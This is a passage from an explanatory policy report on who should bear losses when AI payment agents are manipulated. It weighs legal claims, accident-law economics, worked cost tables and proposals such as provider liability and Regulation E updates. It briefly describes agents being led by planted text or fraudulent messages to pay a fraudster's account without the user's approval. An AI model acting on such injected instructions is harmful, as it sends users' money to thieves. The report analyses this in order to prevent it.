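A user may have a better claim if the provider misled her about the product. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of an agent that claims to work for the consumer but has an undisclosed loyalty to someone else. The user in Case A might also have such a claim if the provider had advertised that its agent checked every new payee when it didn't.

Only the government can enforce the main federal ban on deceptive business practices, but most states have similar laws that let consumers sue. Many of these laws let consumers who win recover their lawyer's fees, which could make a $2,000 case affordable to bring. A user who assumed the agent was safe without being told so would have a weaker claim.

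### Case A against the provider

The householder can bring several of these claims together. The table assumes that the provider's software sent the 2,000 on the fraudster's instructions and that she has had no refund.

| Claim | Main obstacle | Could it cover the 2,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The terms may promise little and cap liability | Yes, up to any valid cap |
| Breach of an agent's duties | A court must first treat the provider as her agent | Yes, up to any valid cap |
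| Negligence | The loss is purely financial | Sometimes |
| Product liability | The rules mostly cover injury and damage to property | Almost certainly not |
| Misleading advertising | She needs a false or misleading claim that affected her | Yes, perhaps with lawyer's fees in the US |

Goodwin expects disputes between users and providers to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist. The householder should save her instruction and the fraudster's message, and ask the provider to keep its log. If the log shows that the agent took the new account number from an unverified message and paid without asking her, she has good evidence that the provider was careless, but the provider has a good defence if she had turned off a setting that would have made the agent ask.

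Even a good case may not be worth bringing. Suppose the victim has an even chance of winning and would lose $300 in fees and time that she couldn't recover. With a $240 cap, she could expect to win $120 on average, which is less than the $300. Without the cap, she could expect $1,000. An American householder should therefore find out whether she can get around the cap before she spends anything on proving how the fraudster tricked her agent.

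## Who should bear the loss?

Current rules often leave the user with the loss from a manipulated payment, even when someone else could have prevented it more cheaply. Economists who study accident law look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of losses and precautions. Their theory suggests that the agent provider should usually bear most of the loss, the bank that received the stolen money a smaller share, and the user at most a small fixed amount. The exact shares are uncertain, because nobody has measured what each precaution costs or how well it works.

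### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed much of this theory in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). According to Posner's *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), Calabresi starts from the principle that accident law should minimize the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. By this test, a $10 precaution that prevents $4 of expected losses isn't worth taking. When a precaution is worthwhile, Calabresi would place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost.

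Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, accept that if information were perfect and negotiation free, people would agree on every worthwhile precaution, whoever initially bore the loss. The householder in Case A would then pay her agent provider to add a good safeguard. But she probably doesn't know which safeguards her agent lacks, and no provider will negotiate with her over one invoice.

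When nobody knows who the cheapest cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would place the loss on whoever can most cheaply get the right party to act. For agent payments, that favors placing the loss first on a bank or a provider, because one contract between them can cover a million customers who could never each negotiate their own.

In *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of an article on strict liability, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) propose that courts ask who is best placed to compare the costs of accidents and precautions and to act on the answer, so that courts don't have to make the comparison themselves. An agent provider can attack its own product a thousand times under different settings and count the thefts, but a user can't.

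Posner, a judge and longtime critic of Calabresi, complains that the book condemned fault-based law without examining how it worked in practice. A similar caution applies here, because the provider's advantage over the user is still mostly an assumption.

### Spreading, reducing and settling losses

Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied these ideas to consumer payments in 1987. Facciolo (2008), in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*, sets out their three principles of loss spreading, loss reduction and loss imposition.

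Loss spreading favors placing a loss on whoever can divide it among many people. Suppose a provider's agents make a million payments of $2,000, and thieves steal one in 2,000. If users bear the losses, 500 of them lose $2,000 each. If the provider bears them, it can recover the $1 million by charging $1 more per payment. Loss reduction means preventing losses, which is Calabresi's concern. Loss imposition concerns the cost of settling who pays, which can easily exceed the amount in dispute if both sides hire lawyers over $2,000.

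Cooter and Rubin concluded that if only the financial institution can reduce a loss, it should bear all of it. If the consumer can also reduce the loss, they thought the two should share it, with the consumer's part kept low. They also wanted liability to be "strict", meaning that nobody has to investigate who was careless. The $50 limit in US law broadly fits this advice. But their analysis dates from long before AI agents. It divides losses between a consumer and a financial institution, and doesn't treat a software company that chooses the payee as a separate party.

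### Strict liability, fault and sharing

Under strict liability, a party pays for a loss however careful it was. Under a fault rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares the two with a simple model. If a party spends *x* on precautions, *p(x)* is the resulting chance of an accident and *h* is the harm, the aim is to minimize:

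total cost = x + p(x)h

A strictly liable provider pays for both its precautions and the harm, so it chooses the level of precaution with the lowest total cost. Under a fault rule, the court has to work out that level and require it. The provider then complies, because it would also have to pay for the harm if it fell short.

Strict liability and a fault rule can produce the same precautions, but the fault rule needs a well-informed court. The right precaution against prompt injection may change with each new model. Under a fault rule, a provider that meets an outdated standard has little legal reason to adopt a better defense, whereas a strictly liable provider would save money by doing so. Shavell adds that a fault rule can encourage too much of a risky activity, because a careful party doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen.

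In the model, strict liability gives victims no reason to take care if they are fully compensated. The usual remedy is to deny compensation to careless victims, but then someone has to judge the victim's conduct, which is slow and expensive.

The parties can also share each loss in fixed proportions. This is cheap to administer, but it gives each party only part of the incentive to prevent losses. A bank that bears half of every loss would not spend $6 on a precaution that prevents $10 in losses, because it would save only $5 itself.

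### What each party can do

The parties to an agent payment have quite different information and powers.

| Party | Can see | Can prevent | Can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her instruction, but often not the planted text | Can confirm an account number, set limits and report quickly | One loss may take a month's pay |
| Agent provider | The instruction, what the agent read and what it did | Can test defenses and require approval for new accounts | Can spread ordinary losses, but one attack may hit many users |
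| Model developer | How the model responds to test attacks | Can train the model to resist them | Can charge every provider that uses the model |
| Sending bank | The payee's account and the user's past payments | Can warn, delay or refuse | Can spread losses across customers |
| Receiving bank | Who opened the account and how money leaves it | Can reject suspicious customers and hold withdrawals | Can spread losses across customers |
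| Merchant | The order and the content of its own site | Can remove planted reviews | Can raise prices, though a small shop may struggle |

Only the provider is likely to have both the user's instruction and the fraudster's message. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A retailer may recognize the company behind an agent but not the particular agent, according to a Fortune article on verifying agent purchases (2026).

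Payment law hasn't always given such companies enough reason to use what they know. In *Clarifying liability for twenty-first-century payment fraud* (Dhameja, Jacob and Porter, 2013), economists and a supervisor from the Federal Reserve system warned that technology firms and retailers might underinvest in security because banks often paid for the fraud. An agent provider is in a similar position today if the loss falls on its users or their banks.

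### A $2,000 payment

An invented example shows how the choice of rule affects prevention. An agent makes a $2,000 payment with a 0.2% chance of manipulation, so the expected loss is $4. The provider can add a defense that costs $1 per payment and cuts the chance to 0.05%. The user can spend $4 worth of time checking the payment, which alone cuts the chance to 0.1%. If both act, the user's check halves the risk that the provider's defense leaves.

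| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| User | $4 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Provider | $1 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Both | $5 | $0.50 | $5.50 |

The provider is the cheapest cost avoider because it can save $3 by spending $1, while the user would have to spend $4 to save $2. If the user bears the loss, she sensibly doesn't check and the provider has no direct reason to add the defense, so the total cost stays at $4. Competition could change this if users knew which agents had the defense and would pay more for them.

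Under either strict liability or a fault rule, the provider adds the defense, which leaves $1 of expected theft. A strictly liable provider has to charge $2 to cover its costs, while under a fault rule it can charge $1 and leave the expected loss with the user. Suppose she values the convenience of an unsupervised payment at $1.50. She would decline at $2 and pay the bill herself, but at $1 she might accept without noticing that the expected loss brings her total cost to $2.

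The answer can also depend on the size of the payment. With the same percentages, adding the user's check to the provider's defense is worthwhile only for payments above $16,000. For an $80,000 house deposit, the check would save $20 on average and take $4 worth of the user's time. A rule that suits household bills may therefore be wrong for the largest payments.

### Why the receiving bank may need a share

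Now suppose the bank that holds the fraudster's account can check suspicious withdrawals. This costs $0.10 per payment and recovers half of any stolen money. With the provider's defense already in place, it saves another $0.50, so the lowest total cost falls to $1.60. (The user still has no reason to check a $2,000 payment.)

| Who bears the theft | Provider adds defense? | Bank checks withdrawals? | Total cost |
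|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, 100% | Yes | No | $2.00 |
| Receiving bank, 100% | No | Yes | $2.10 |
| Half each | No | Yes | $2.10 |
| Provider 75%, bank 25% | Yes | Yes | $1.60 |

An equal split fails here because it gives the provider too little reason to add its defense. Once the bank checks withdrawals, that defense reduces expected theft from $2.00 to $0.50, a saving of $1.50. The provider's half would be $0.75, which is less than the $1 the defense costs. Both will act only if the provider bears at least two-thirds of the loss and the bank at least a fifth. Britain's equal split between sending and receiving banks was easy to administer, but an equal split may not suit an agent provider and a bank.

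A regulator is unlikely to know the right percentages. It could instead make the provider pay unless the receiving bank skipped a required check, in which case the bank would pay. In the example, both would then take their precautions, because neither could pass the cost of its own failure to the other. Someone would still have to decide which check to require and whether the bank made it.

Uncertainty about who will pay can itself cause harm. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. If neither knows which of them a court will later decide could have prevented the accident at lower cost, each takes too little care, partly because its care also protects the other from liability. The paper calls this a "tragedy of common safety". Fines can work better because a party that breaks a safety rule pays even if no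 accident happens.

A regulator could fine a provider whose agents pay new accounts without confirmation, even before a theft occurs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that their result assumes an ideal regulator, free from capture by the industry. A fine also doesn't return the householder's money, so it could only supplement a refund rule.

### Four proposals

The simplest proposal is that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. A New York enforcement attorney proposed this at a banking conference in November 2026, PYMNTS reported. It would put the cost on the party that designs the agent and can change it for every user at once.

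The word "exceeds" is a problem because it plausibly covers Case A but not Case B, where the agent broke no instruction. A provider could also reduce its liability by encouraging users to give broader instructions, since an agent told to "handle my bills" can hardly exceed that instruction. A rule that covered manipulation, whether or not the agent exceeded its instructions, would avoid that incentive. The rule could also require the provider, which holds the log, to prove that no manipulation occurred. This would give the provider a reason to keep good records.

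The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private network rules for everyone involved, including developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. Card networks are an encouraging precedent, because they already promise consumers more protection than federal law requires and charge merchants fees that help pay for it. A network can also change its rules faster than Congress can pass a law. Gillette and Walt (2008), in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, see some value in a limited number of payment methods with different rules, so that people can choose the protection they want.

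But private rules can also move losses onto consumers. Visa's rules of October 24, 2026, make cardholders responsible for any actions of an agent payment provider, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). The rules add no new dispute procedure and can't override the federal $50 limit on liability for unauthorized credit card use. American Express, by contrast, has promised to cover some agent errors. Levitin's *Private Disordering* (2011) criticizes the card networks' private fraud rules and defends federal caps on consumer losses.

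A payment network's rules also apply only to payments made through that network. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may send payments through newer systems with fewer protections. In Case B, the user might save a few dollars on the appliance but lose the right to a chargeback because of a payment method the agent chose.

In March 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, asked the CFPB to update Regulation E. According to Chargeflow, the center wants consumers who use an approved agent to keep their right to have errors corrected. If the new rule covered manipulation, the householder in Case A could go straight to her bank and would owe no more than $50. Calabresi and Melamed would see an advantage in this, because the bank could demand repayment from the agent provider as a condition of access to its customers' accounts.

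Banks could fairly object that they would be guaranteeing software they neither built nor chose. A bank might also approve only its own agent and those of a few large partners. An independent approval process with published standards would reduce that danger, though somebody would have to run and pay for it. The change would do little in Case B, because Regulation E doesn't cover goods that never arrive.

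Wagman, a Harvard fellow who founded an AI company, wants more detailed mandates and an advance agreement about who pays when an agent misuses its authority. The agreement might assign each kind of harm to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. This would avoid a separate argument after every failure, and insurers could price a risk more easily if they knew who bore it. Wagman doubts that private standards alone will achieve this, since every company involved would prefer someone else to pay.

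To agree in advance on who bears a loss, people have to decide who could prevent it at the lowest cost before they know what attackers will do. The provider may be best placed to stop hidden text in an email, and a shop to stop planted reviews on its own site. A single rule will sometimes choose the wrong party, but a long list of exceptions would bring back the disputes the agreement was meant to prevent. A reasonable compromise might be to hold the provider liable by default, with a few exceptions for cases where another party skipped a specific check.

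Wagman also wants agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty, in case providers start earning money from the merchants their agents choose. The European Commission proposed something similar on November 11, 2026, in the Digital Fairness Act. According to Chargeflow, a provider that is paid or has a conflict of interest would have to disclose that and get the consumer's confirmation before a purchase. Consumers could choose whether every contract, some or none would need their approval. The proposal would allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover in some cases. However, it doesn't specify who bears the loss from a manipulated payment, and its agent rules exclude financial services.

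### The chip-card precedent

Wagman offers the American move to chip cards as a model. Before October 2015, card issuers generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. That month, the card networks moved certain counterfeit losses to whichever side had not adopted chips. If a thief copied the magnetic stripe of a chip card and used the copy in a shop without a chip reader, the shop's side had to pay.

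No law forced merchants to buy chip readers. *A Chip Off the Old Block* (Cooper and Zywicki, 2017) argues that shifting liability can work better than a mandate because fraud risk varies between businesses and each can act on what it knows about its own. A new terminal cost roughly $500 to $1,000, so a bakery that saw $20 of counterfeit fraud a year could sensibly keep its old one, while an electronics shop that saw $5,000 would replace it.

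The new cards cost about $2 each, compared with pennies for the old ones. Merchants including Kroger and Home Depot filed antitrust suits over the networks' chip-card rules. Cooper and Zywicki think merchants' demands for PINs had more to do with steering customers toward cheaper debit payments than with security. Their analysis assumes that a card network will choose the mix of precautions that is best for the whole system, which is close to what those merchants disputed.

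According to Federal Reserve figures, the rate of in-person card fraud fell from 2015 to 2016, but remote fraud rose enough to leave the overall rate almost unchanged. Chips don't protect purchases made by typing in a card number. Some thieves probably moved online, but online shopping was also growing, and these totals can't show how much of the rise each caused.

An agent version of the shift could make a provider bear the loss if its agent sent money to a new account without approval through a channel the agent couldn't control. If the user approved the right account and the bank paid another one, the bank would bear the loss. This rule would suit Case A fairly well, because an arbiter could easily check whether the provider had asked for approval. The rule would still fail if the user approved the fraudster's account number. Case B has no equivalent of the chip reader, because no tool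 can reliably recognize a fraudulent shop. Fraudsters would also have the same reason as card thieves to move elsewhere, perhaps to agents that pay in stablecoins.

### Would provider liability do more harm than good?

Some useful agents would probably become more expensive, or never reach the market, if providers had to pay for manipulated payments. In the $2,000 example, a strictly liable provider would charge $2, or 0.1% of the payment. But users would otherwise face $4 of expected theft, so they would be better off on average. A stronger worry is that providers can't yet estimate the risk, so they might withdraw features that users would gladly pay for.

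The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, cited in Hylton (2013), found the case for product liability weak for many products. When buyers can recognize a dangerous product, its maker already has an incentive to improve it, and lawsuits are an expensive way to strengthen that incentive. Their argument is less persuasive for agents, because users can't easily tell how well their agents resist attack. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, even two models from the same company differed enormously in resistance. Automatic refunds from a bank or provider would also cost much less to settle than lawsuits.

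Liability might even speed adoption. In a September 2026 speech, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller called lack of trust the biggest barrier to agent shopping, according to Chargeflow. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 law behind Regulation E with giving consumers the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments. That history suggests legal protection can help, but cards were also convenient, so we can't tell how much of the shift the law caused.

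The danger to small providers is more serious. If one attack hit thousands of customers at once, a large technology company could repay them all, but a startup probably couldn't. Exempting small firms would be a poor answer because it would shift more of the risk to customers of the companies least able to compensate them. Bankruptcy also leaves customers with losses, and a firm that couldn't pay for the largest losses has less reason to prevent them. Regulators could require insurance or collateral and let new providers start by handling only small payments. These requirements would still cost a startup more per customer, so provider liability would probably favor large firms to some extent.

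The remaining objection is that users would become careless. Economic theory predicts some carelessness, and Posner notes research suggesting that compensation for workplace injuries may have made workers less careful. The British evaluation of scam refunds found no such effect, though its tests could have missed a modest one. In the $2,000 example, it would be harmless for users to be somewhat less careful, because the user's check costs more than it saves.

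People also don't watch their accounts as closely as the theory assumes, even when their own money is at stake. Facciolo repeats a story from the internet about a couple who didn't notice a $75 monthly charge from a pornography site for five years, which would come to $4,500. Facciolo argues that payments have become too numerous and complex for ordinary account holders to monitor, so financial institutions should do it. An agent that makes dozens of small payments a week would make monitoring even harder.

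Making the user bear a small share of the loss could encourage some useful care if that share depended on something she can easily do. With the provider's defense in place, a flat $50 share would cost her only 2.5 cents per payment on average, far too little to make her spend $4 worth of time checking. But if she owed the $50 only when she failed to report a theft promptly, she would have a good reason to call her bank as soon as the contractor complained.
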